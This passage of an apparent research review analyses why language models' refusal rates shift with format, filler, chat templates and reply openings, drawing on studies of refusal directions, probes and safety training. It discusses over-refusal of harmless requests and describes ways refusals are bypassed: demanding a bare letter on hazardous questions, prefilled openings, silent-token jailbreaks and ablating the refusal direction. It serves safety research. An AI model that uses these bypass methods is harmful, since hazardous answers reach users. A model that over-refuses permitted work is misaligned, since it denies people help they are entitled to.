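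Liu and colleagues tracked this process during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. In the first 40 steps, the score and over-refusal both rose quickly, and the model's safety came to depend more on the template. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as the model shifting its reliance from layout to vocabulary. After that, the score was near its maximum and the training signal faded. The curves are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because a growing reluctance to answer anything would also raise over-refusal while the score stayed high.

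They also found that models with safety training refused fewer harmful requests when the chat template was missing, even though the user's words were the same. A defender of the disruption view could reply that a missing template makes the input unusual for a chat model. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models learn accidental links between sentence structure and subject matter, which can override refusals.

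If the learned-cue view is right, a short, ordinary edit can change the refusal rate as much as 100,000 tokens of filler can, and the model should still be able to do the task. The edit can make refusals more or less common, because some features accompany refusals in training and others accompany answers. Two models with different training data may respond to the same edit in opposite ways. This flexibility is a weakness, because researchers who don't know the training data can find some cue to explain almost any result after the fact.

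### Asking for a letter

The most detailed test concerns answer format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They gave the questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, they listed four options and told the model to reply with only a letter. In the open-ended form, they left out the options and reworded 830 questions that referred to them.

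The team had to measure refusal differently for the two forms. For the open-ended questions, they sampled ten answers per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for stock refusal phrases. For the multiple-choice questions, they took the model's most likely next token and counted it as a refusal unless it was one of the four answer letters.

Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended answers (3,713 of 36,680) and Qwen in 1.3% (375 of 29,344). Llama refused some questions in at least six of ten open-ended answers, but it almost always chose a letter when the same questions were multiple-choice. It chose the correct letter about as often for these questions as for the ones it never refused, so the missing refusals are not explained by the multiple-choice prompt generally disrupting the model.

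The team used a tuned lens to see where the two forms diverge inside the model. A language model processes its input in layers (32 in Llama), and a tuned lens translates the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. With multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the question in open-ended form, and the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal stayed near zero throughout. With open-ended prompts, the probability of that token rose slowly from about layer 11 in Llama, and it rose further for the questions that Llama mostly refused.

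The team also measured how closely the model's activations align with the refusal direction, along which refusal becomes more likely. A score of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. At layer 11 of Llama, the questions it mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. The multiple-choice format therefore removed more than nine tenths of the gap between these questions and harmless prompts. That gap was already small in open-ended form, perhaps because the team had derived the direction from a different set of prompts.

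None of this shows that choosing a letter prevents a refusal, so Epifantsev and colleagues tested that by intervening in the model. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the input to another. The team ranked Llama's heads by how strongly they favoured the four letters, then switched off the top ten while the model answered multiple-choice questions that it mostly refused in open-ended form. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little.

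Some of that rise is arithmetic, because when one token loses probability, others must gain it. But if all the alternatives had gained in proportion, the refusal token's probability would have risen by about half, and it rose six- or sevenfold. So the heads seem to compete with refusal. Still, at a refusal probability of 0.05, the model would nearly always answer.

The order of the layers also casts doubt on the argument by Epifantsev and colleagues that a fast route to the answer letter prevents a slower build-up of refusal. Alignment with the refusal direction is already low at layer 11, before the letter emerges at layers 15 to 18, and the heads they switched off are later still, in layers 24 to 31. Something before the choice of a letter must have weakened the refusal signal.

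Another experiment suggests that the demand for a bare letter lowers refusal, and that the answer options themselves matter little. It tested the sentence announcing a multiple-choice question separately from the one demanding a bare letter, using 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form. With the options listed and only the announcement added, the probability of the refusal token stayed between 0.34 and 0.52. The demand for a letter cut it from about 0.5 to about 0.05, in all three wordings and wherever the demand appeared in the prompt.

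This is clearer evidence for the effect of answer format than for that of learned cues. A cue in the strict sense is a feature that happens to accompany harmful examples, whereas a demand for a single letter is an instruction, and a model that follows it cannot refuse. Llama may have learned from its training data that exam questions always get a letter, or it may prioritize any explicit instruction about form. The requests also differ somewhat, since a letter gives the user less than a written explanation would. It might be reasonable for a model like GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on the safety of the answer, to treat the two forms differently. But the letter still identifies the fact that Llama declines to state in the open-ended form.

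Qwen supports only part of the account. It also committed to a letter when the prompt demanded one, but its alignment with the refusal direction was near zero in both forms, and the team had only 67 refused questions. When they switched off the heads that favoured letters, Qwen mostly kept its letter and refusal did not return. According to the paper's limitations section, refusal also did not return when a system prompt demanded the letter. The causal evidence therefore comes from one small model under one kind of prompt.

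*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) gave 14 models harmful requests as multiple-choice questions with no option to refuse. Some models that had refused the open-ended version chose one of the answers.

### A format gap in other safety scores

Epifantsev and colleagues also cite a finding that safety scores shift by 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. That figure, from Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), does not concern refusal. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both formats and collected 4,400 responses. The table shows the share of responses that were safe or correct.

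| Subject of the questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Gringras used XSTest in the paper's main experiment but left it out of this comparison, so the comparison contains no harmful requests for a model to refuse. The scoring also differed between formats, with a program scoring the multiple-choice letters and a language model judging the open-ended answers. Gringras attributes the gap to measurement, not to a change in the models' underlying safety. The gap also varied widely between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher with open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher. These figures are a good reason to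 distrust safety scores from a single format, but they are not a second demonstration that multiple choice suppresses refusal.

### Strict formats and harmless tasks

If a demand for a bare label leaves no room for a refusal, it should also reduce over-refusal. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested this with 16 open models and three harmless labelling tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive a text is. Most prompts asked how a member of some social group, such as a Muslim or a woman, would label the text. The loosest prompts just asked for a classification, stricter ones demanded only the label, and the strictest also required the model to pick one of the options.

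Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to refuse more when the prompt does not force an answer. They report five models' refusal rates for the loosest prompts in the offensiveness task. They spread the prompts evenly over three levels of strictness, so each model's average rate for the two stricter levels can be calculated from its rate for the loosest prompts and its overall rate. The last column shows this average.

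| Model | All prompts | Loosest prompts | Stricter prompts (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.5% | 60.9% | about 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 74.3% | about 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 54.6% | about 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 17.3% | 52.0% | about 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 39.7% | about 0% |

On this calculation, the conclusion holds for three of the models and reverses for the other two. Qwen 1.5 32B refused about half of the loosest prompts and almost none of the stricter ones, while both Llama 2 models refused more when the prompt demanded a label. A strict format therefore does not always reduce refusal. The models may differ because they learned different cues from their training data, though the study offers no evidence about what those cues might be.

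Without a persona in the prompt, Qwen 1.5 32B refused nothing in the offensiveness task and Gemma 2 9B refused almost nothing, so their refusals required both a social group and the freedom to answer at length. Refusal rates also varied by group, averaging 14.7% across the models for prompts about a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. The similar rates for Black and White personas look more like a reaction to the mention of race than a judgement about who needs protection. But a persona changes what the user asks, so this part of the study does not test a change that leaves the content of the request the same.

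Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase, even if the model then gave a rating. Only a loose prompt allows such a preface, so some of the difference between loose and strict prompts may come from how the models phrased their answers.

The problem is also smaller in many newer models. Llama 3.2 3B and both Qwen 2.5 models refused at most 0.2% of the offensiveness prompts. In a statistical comparison of all the factors, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task and the persona, and the wording and strictness of the prompt mattered least. But strictness had opposite effects in different models, and the comparison pools them, so it may understate how much format matters within any one model.

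### How the answer begins

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested a change that, unlike a demand for a label, has hardly any meaning. They supplied the first word or two of the reply to each XSTest question and let the model continue, eight times per question. They used the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose training data is public. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as a chat assistant. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled each reply for refusal and, separately, for harmful content.

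The table shows the results for several openings. The d′ values in the last column follow from the two refusal rates.

| Opening of the reply | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused | Harmful replies to unsafe questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% | 1.8 |
| Neutral word | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% | 1.0 |
| Same word, different punctuation and whitespace before it | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.6 |
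| Words of agreement | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% | 0.9 |
| Apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% | 1.3 |

As expected, an apology leads to refusal and words of agreement lead to compliance. The two forms of the neutral word differ only in punctuation and whitespace, yet one form more than doubled the refusals of unsafe questions compared with the other and nearly eliminated harmful replies. The same form also reduced refusals of safe questions, so it improved discriminability, whereas the apology made the model refuse nearly everything.

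The refusal rates probably differ because the model associates the two forms with different kinds of text. Wang and colleagues compared the model's activations with those it produces for documents from its training data. Immediately after the form with more refusals, the closest matches were all synthetic reasoning traces, which work through a problem before answering it. After the other form, only a quarter were, and the share soon fell to 4%. Replies to the form with more refusals also averaged about 600 tokens, compared with 140 for the other. The punctuation and whitespace in the form with more refusals seem to have led the model to discuss the request before answering, and it then more often concluded that it should refuse.

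Wang and colleagues showed that training data can create such a cue for mathematics. They replaced a common opening word of reasoning traces with an unrelated noun in part of the training data, then retrained the model. When a reply started with that noun, the retrained model solved 37.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text. They made no such edit for refusals, so the evidence linking training data to refusal is the similarity in activations.

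The effect also did not carry over to two Qwen3 base models, which refused fewer unsafe questions with the form that made Olmo refuse more. Apologies and agreement worked much as they did in Olmo. If cues depend on training data, meaningful openings should work alike across models, while the effects of arbitrary ones should differ. But Wang and colleagues edited training data only for Olmo and one other open model, so this explanation is a guess for Qwen.

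WildGuard's labels call for some caution. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found no reply in its training data labeled both a refusal and harmful. A judge trained on this data may treat refusal wording as a sign that a reply is harmless. It could then miss harmful content that follows an apology, or that appears in a long reply that first calls the request illegal. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 42.4% versus 0.2%.

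### Remnants of harmful examples

Olmo's refusals came from ordinary training text, with no separate stage of safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* examines how safety training adds cues of its own. The team had GPT-4o pick out the harmless events in harmful requests from a safety training set. For example, a request for help with fake customer testimonials includes the harmless activity of making a video. GPT-4o then rewrote each request to leave only the harmless part, and the team kept the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. The paper calls these rewrites refusal triggers. They retain much of the wording of the harmful requests but ask for nothing harmful.

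The team then wrote three more versions of each trigger, each less similar to the original, and measured refusals before and after safety training. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. In a version of Llama 3 whose publisher had removed most of its refusals, training raised the refusal rate from 3.6% to 71.4% for the triggers and from 2.0% to 45.4% for the least similar versions. In Llama 2, with a slightly different training method, the rate rose from 22.2% to 66.9% for the triggers and from 3.2% to 31.7% for the least similar versions.

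The learned-cue view predicts that pattern, but the versions differ in more than similarity. The least similar ones are also vaguer and leave out details, and Llama 2 refused them much less often even before the training. Some of the difference probably reflects how alarming the text sounds. In Llama 3, the refusal rate for the least similar versions rose by more than 40 points, which also suggests that training made the model more likely to refuse in general.

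In Llama 2's activations, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. The team compared each request in a set of everyday questions with its 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers, using activations at the last token of the prompt from layer 15 onwards. The refused requests had the higher average similarity in every case. The paper concludes that triggers draw nearby requests into refusal. But the model refused about 95% of the triggers after this training, and late activations at the last token partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, so a request and a trigger may be similar there because the model is about to refuse both. A comparison in earlier layers, or in the model before safety training, would be a better test.

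### Training against the cues

The proposed remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use these pairs as the harmless part of the safety training. The team compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. The table shows refusal rates for Llama 3.

| Requests | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
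| Everyday questions (harmless) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics (harmless) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset (harmless) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 20% | 100% | 97% |

Far fewer examples thus worked much better, though the model complied with harmful requests slightly more often. JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests mirror its 100 harmful ones, so it can be used to test how well the model distinguishes the two. With the usual correction for rates of 100%, d′, a measure of that ability, was about 0.4 before safety training, 0.9 with Alpaca and 1.7 with the triggers. The model therefore got better at separating the two kinds of request, rather than just becoming more willing to answer.

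The remedy is less complete than the paper suggests. The paper says over-refusal fell below its level before safety training, but in its own results over-refusal stayed above that level in 16 of 20 comparisons across models and methods. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, models given the remedy still refused more than half of the harmless requests in every setting.

The school mathematics result does not fit the explanation well. Arithmetic word problems have little in common with harmful requests, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all of them, and 248 triggers reduced the refusal rate to 1%. The paper attributes the large gains on technical tasks to words such as "drop" and "inject", which sound dangerous in a security context and are routine in database code. That may be true of database questions, but it does not explain the arithmetic refusals. Those look more like a general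 reluctance to answer, which the triggers happened to reduce.

Even so, the similarity of the harmless examples mattered. When the team trained on the least similar versions instead of the triggers themselves, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, but harmful compliance on another test set fell from about 8% to 4%.

Liu and colleagues proposed a similar remedy based on single words. They masked each word of a harmful request in turn, measured how much the probability of refusal changed, and had a language model write harmless requests around the most influential words. They also trained the model to make the same decision when it could not attend to the chat template. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, this reduced over-refusal by more than 58% and the loss of safety without the template by up to 72%, so some dependence on the template remained. The second result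 bears more directly on the view that refusal responds to format and learned cues, because the template has nothing to do with what the user wants.

### What cues do not explain

Some changes in refusal grow with the amount of text, whereas a cue should have its effect as soon as it appears. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano refused more as they added more random tokens, which are unlikely to resemble anything in its safety training. In Eliav's experiment, both the layout and the length of the text affected how often models declined to answer. If a long context is itself a cue, this view is hard to distinguish from the disruption view with a learned default.

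The view also has trouble explaining why, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the average refusal rate stayed between 75% and 82% across different forms of the same harmful requests. If refusal depended mainly on surface features, changing them should have moved the average further, unless increases and decreases cancelled out. Models must respond to something that stays the same across these forms, and the learned-cue view does not identify it.

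The view also gives little basis for predicting whether a change will raise or lower refusals. Demanding a label reduced refusals in Gemma 2 and apparently increased them in Llama 2, and the same change of punctuation and whitespace had opposite effects in Olmo and Qwen. The view is compatible with all of these results, but nobody predicted them from the training data beforehand. Researchers could edit the examples that teach an open model like Olmo to refuse, and predict which prompts it will then refuse.

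It is also unclear whether a model still recognizes harm when a cue prevents a refusal. When Llama picks a letter, its activations align little with the refusal direction. But that direction tracks refusal rather than recognition of harm, so the model could register that a question is hazardous and answer it anyway.

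## The view that models recognise harm but their threshold for refusing moves

According to the threshold view, a model that answers a hazardous question has usually recognised the hazard. The model first computes how harmful a request is, and a separate step produces a refusal if the result is high enough. Filler, layout and answer format carry no information about harm, so they affect only the second step. "Recognising" harm here means only that the model's activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests, and that later computation can use the difference.

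On this view, an irrelevant change moves the model's threshold for refusing (the criterion, in signal detection theory) without changing how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). This would explain why Llama 3.1 8B stopped refusing with 128 padding tokens but could still carry out the requests. The view is also consistent with the same filler making one model refuse more and another refuse less, since a threshold can move up or down.

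A looser version of the view, easily confused with this one, is that models still recognise harm but this recognition has less influence on whether they refuse. d′ would then fall, just as it would if the models stopped recognising harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a developer would repair the link between recognition and refusal in the first case, but add better safety data in the second. Refusal rates do not distinguish the two cases, so most of the evidence comes from inside the models.

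### How researchers compute a refusal direction

At each layer and token, a model's activations are a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions. They run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the points for each set at a chosen layer and token, and subtract:

r = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests

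The result, r, is the vector from the harmless average to the harmful one. Researchers can add a multiple of r to the activations while the model writes its reply, or remove the direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along r.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed and added a single direction in the activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A single quantity seemed to control whether a model refuses, much as a threshold would.

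The calculation does not establish, however, that the "refusal direction" represents refusal. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages can reflect harm as well as a coming refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger instead. Epifantsev and colleagues compared the averages for refused and non-refused prompts, which ties the direction more closely to behaviour, but harm and refusal remain mixed as long as the refused prompts are mostly the harmful ones.

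### Several directions with one effect

Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as crime, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the alignment between two of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated.

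Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma then refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. The choice of direction affected the style of the refusals more than their frequency, with one producing moral objections and another short expressions of confusion. The two rates rose together even where the effect was weaker. With the direction for incomplete requests, Llama 3 refused 65% of harmful requests and 70% of harmless ones.

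Joad and colleagues built their test set so that each model, before any intervention, refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Discriminability, the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, therefore started at zero on this set, so the results were almost bound to look like a movable threshold. The experiment shows that none of the directions improves discriminability, but it cannot show whether pushing a model towards refusal also reduces it.

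Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models stopped making most safety refusals but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or impossible for them. Safety refusals and refusals for lack of information therefore rely partly on different components. Padding could increase the second kind, as in Eliav's questions about fictional stars, without changing any threshold for harm.

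### Safety prompts and the origin of the threshold account

The threshold account goes back to *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which considered two ways a safety prompt could work. It might help a model recognise harmful questions, or it might make the model more likely to refuse questions it already recognises as harmful.

To compare these, the team had GPT-3.5 write pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that used the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative to deceive others and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They discarded pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused and matched the harmful and harmless questions for length, which left 100 of each. They put these to eight open chat models of about seven billion parameters, with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, and sampled 20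 replies per question. The table shows the results for Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, without → with prompt | Harmless questions refused, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |
| Code Llama | 4% → 1% | 6% → 20% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| Orca 2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 65% → 20% | 0% → 5% |
| Mistral 0.2 | 27% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
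| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% → 12% | 0% → 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% |

With the prompt, every model refused more harmless questions, and those that had complied with harmful ones did so less often. Llama 2 already refused every harmful question, so the prompt only made it refuse more harmless ones.

Zheng and colleagues then took the top-layer activations at the last input token and reduced them to the two dimensions in which they varied most. Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt. This held even for models that answered most of the harmful questions, so a failure to refuse did not mean that the model could not distinguish the two kinds. Adding safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses, without noticeably widening the gap between them. The team concluded that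 the prompts raise the overall probability of refusal instead of improving recognition of harm.

The refusal rates support that conclusion more strongly for some models than for others. With the usual correction for rates of 0% and 100%, Vicuna's d′ was about 3.0 both with and without the prompt, while its criterion fell from 0.7 to −0.1, so the change was almost entirely a shift in threshold. In the 1210 version of OpenChat, however, d′ rose from about 2.4 to 4.0. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because 100 harmless questions are too few to measure the true refusal rate of a model that refuses none of them. The team also identified refusals differently for the two kinds of question. They searched replies to harmless questions for stock phrases, but used a safety classifier on replies to harmful ones and counted every safe reply as a refusal.

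The study explains how a threshold could move, but applying that explanation to filler is an analogy, because a safety prompt contains an instruction to be cautious and filler does not.

### Prompts optimised to separate the two kinds

Zheng and colleagues used their account to build better safety prompts. They replaced a prompt's words with adjustable numbers like those the model computes from words, and trained these numbers on the same 200 questions. The training moved harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones the opposite way, without changing the model itself.

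With Meta's original prompt, the eight models complied on average with 9.8% of harmful requests in one outside test set and 10.3% in another. With the optimised version, these rates fell to 1.6% and 1.4%. The models also refused fewer new harmless questions, down from 7.1% to 2.0%, and the quality of their answers to ordinary instructions hardly changed.

This result supports the claim about recognition more strongly than the plots do. The optimised prompt is the same for every question, so it cannot contain information about which questions are harmful. If it makes a model refuse more harmful questions and fewer harmless ones, the model must already compute something that distinguishes the two, and be able to use it in deciding whether to refuse.

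The team's training had two main terms, one that moved questions along the refusal direction and one that pushed harmful and harmless questions apart. Without the first term, harmful compliance stayed at 7.8% and 10.0%, close to its level with the original prompt, compared with 1.8% and 0.5% without the second. Separating harmful from harmless questions therefore did little unless the training also acted on refusal. But the optimised prompts did more than shift a threshold, since the model both complied with fewer harmful questions and refused fewer harmless ones. Text in front of a request can evidently change how well a model connects harm to refusal, and filler might accidentally weaken that connection.

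### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zheng and colleagues measured activations just before the reply, where a signal for harm and a signal for refusal are hardest to tell apart. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at both the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes at the end of the chat template's closing markers, just before the reply. They chose these positions because models refuse much less when the closing markers are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those markers.

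The model's mistakes are the informative cases, because in them it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the request, the model's representations of harmful requests it accepted lay closer to those of refused harmful requests than to those of accepted harmless ones, and harmless requests it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model represents harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

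They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position using the usual difference of averages. In Llama 2, its alignment with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they could not use refusals to show that the two directions do different things. Instead, they attached a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that judged a request harmful would then answer with a word of agreement.

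Zhao and colleagues report that adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No" when they either reversed the harmfulness direction or added the refusal direction.

The results for the refusal direction are hard to interpret. "No" is both the correct judgement of a harmless request and a typical word of refusal, so an unchanged "No" does not show that the model's judgement stayed the same. For a request about making a bomb, the refusal direction produced the answer that the request could do no harm. Taken literally, this is a changed judgement about harm, but more likely the direction raises the probability of negative words.

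A reader of the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised the related objection that a model which answers "No" has not declined to answer. The team replied that "refusal rate" in this test meant the share of "No" answers, and that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting the words that models use in refusals. They expected that without the forced choice, some replies would decline and others would say something like "No".

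The harmfulness direction gives the clearer result because it pushed the model towards a word of agreement, whereas a general push towards refusal would do the opposite. Retests have only partly reproduced this result. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of answers from Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% from Llama 3.1 8B. But when the Llama test was repeated at a matched strength, with random directions for comparison, the harm direction flipped no answers and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harm signal is therefore much stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

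### How separate the two steps are

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, it should be possible to change refusal without changing moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson found that this depends on the model. In OLMo 3 7B, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and barely affected accuracy on questions of right and wrong (73% against 75%). In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Llama's refusals and moral judgement seem to share internal mechanisms, which does not fit the view that a model assesses harm in one step and decides whether to refuse in another.

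The same study tested what information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests with opposite moral verdicts and copied part of the activations from one into the other, starting with a narrow slice of the model's moral information and widening it. In OLMo, the effect on moral judgement grew with the slice, from 5% to 66% of the effect of copying everything. The effect on refusal rose to 27% and then levelled off, at about what a single harm direction could achieve. Refusal in OLMo therefore appears to depend on a narrow cue for harm, and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama, refusal responded about as broadly as moral judgement did (85% against 79%).

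The OLMo result is based on 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so there was little refusal to explain.

In other models, recognising harm is closely linked to refusing. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that artificially strengthening the harm signal in Qwen 2.5 and Mistral led to refusal in more than 93% of the cases where it changed how the model interpreted an instruction. When the prompt was the start of a story, the same intervention made the story darker but did not cause a refusal. This is consistent with a two-step process in which harm leads to refusal only if someone is asking for something. It also means that if a layout or filler text stopped these models from refusing while the harm signal stayed at full strength, it would have to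 break that strong link.

### What a readable signal proves

Probes, the simple classifiers that read a property from activations, often detect harm well. Zhao and colleagues built one from their harmfulness signal. On Qwen 2, it detected 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasive wording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that a detector built from a model's internal states outperformed the best open safety classifiers on several test sets.

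But a probe may detect something simpler than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests performed poorly on data unlike their training data, and that methods that only count short word sequences did about as well as the probes on the original data. Controlled tests showed that the probes had learned trigger words and instruction patterns. This is a serious problem for testing the threshold view with padding, because filler leaves the trigger words in place. Such a probe would still detect a harm signal even if the model no longer represented what the user wanted.

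Matched questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Zheng and colleagues' pairs, the two questions share a verb and a format, but the harmful one may still contain a word like "crime". When the team matched less carefully, replacing the harmful questions with commands but keeping the harmless ones as questions, the optimised prompts lowered the quality score of ordinary answers from 63.5 to 59.0. They suspect that the difference in format distorted the directions.

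Harm may not be a single property either. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1* tracked the directions for several kinds of harm through training and found that they share some structure but never merge. A probe trained on fraud and violence could miss a change in how a model represents biological hazards.

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives an example from outside safety, using questions about people and things that do not exist. In Gemma, a probe separated real from invented names without error, yet the model usually made up an answer about the invented ones. Llama declined to answer about them, although the direction the probe found was as unrelated to refusal in Llama as in Gemma. Llama must therefore have told the names apart in some other way. Finding both a harm signal and a refusal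 signal in a model does not establish that the first causes the second.

Interventions are better evidence. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary the amount of computation for each token. It describes two cases in which a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a prompt as harmful, yet a single change to the later computation changed whether the final answer was safe. In those cases, at least, the outcome depended on computation that took place after the harm was detectable.

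### When the gap narrows

The best recent evidence that models can still recognise harm after their refusals weaken comes from fine-tuning on harmless data, which sometimes weakens refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the harmfulness and refusal directions, as a fraction of the distance before fine-tuning. Where refusal had weakened, the median fraction was 1.01 along the harmfulness direction and 0.43 along the refusal direction. Where it had not, the figures were 1.01 and 0.88. The contrast held for every method the study used to read the signals, though it was smaller on XSTest.

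These figures support the looser version of the view over the strict one. If fine-tuning had moved only the threshold, harmful and harmless requests would have shifted together along the refusal direction, and the distance between them would have stayed the same. That distance shrank by more than half, so the models carried less of the distinction into the decision. Some of this loss was only apparent, because fine-tuning had moved part of the distinction to where the original probe did not measure it. A probe trained on the original model recovered 0.38 of the original separation, while a new probe trained on each fine-tuned model, at the position where the reply begins, recovered 0.67.

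Fine-tuning changes the model, whereas padding changes only the input, and there is little direct evidence about padding. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that meaningless tokens can move both harmful and harmless prompts towards the boundary between them. If the two groups approach the boundary from opposite sides, they also approach each other, which makes them harder to tell apart rather than shifting the threshold for refusing. Yu and colleagues interpret the change as the model treating the input as less harmful. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* fits the threshold view better, since unusual encodings weakened the refusal signal more than they weakened information about the topic. But a model can keep track of a topic without recognising that a request about it is harmful.

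Some deliberate attacks suppress the model's recognition of harm as well as its refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that only some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harm signal stays high, and *HARC* (2026) reports attacks that suppress both signals before the model starts to answer. Irrelevant text does not always move the threshold. When Arditi and colleagues added random text after harmful requests as a control in one small model, the refusal signal stayed high. The view does not predict when irrelevant text should move the threshold, or in which direction.

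The position of the padding also limits what a probe can establish. Chat models of this kind compute the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so padding after a request cannot change the harm signal at the request's last token. Finding the signal intact there is therefore no evidence for the threshold view. Padding before the request can damage the signal, so a probe can then test whether the model still recognises the harm.

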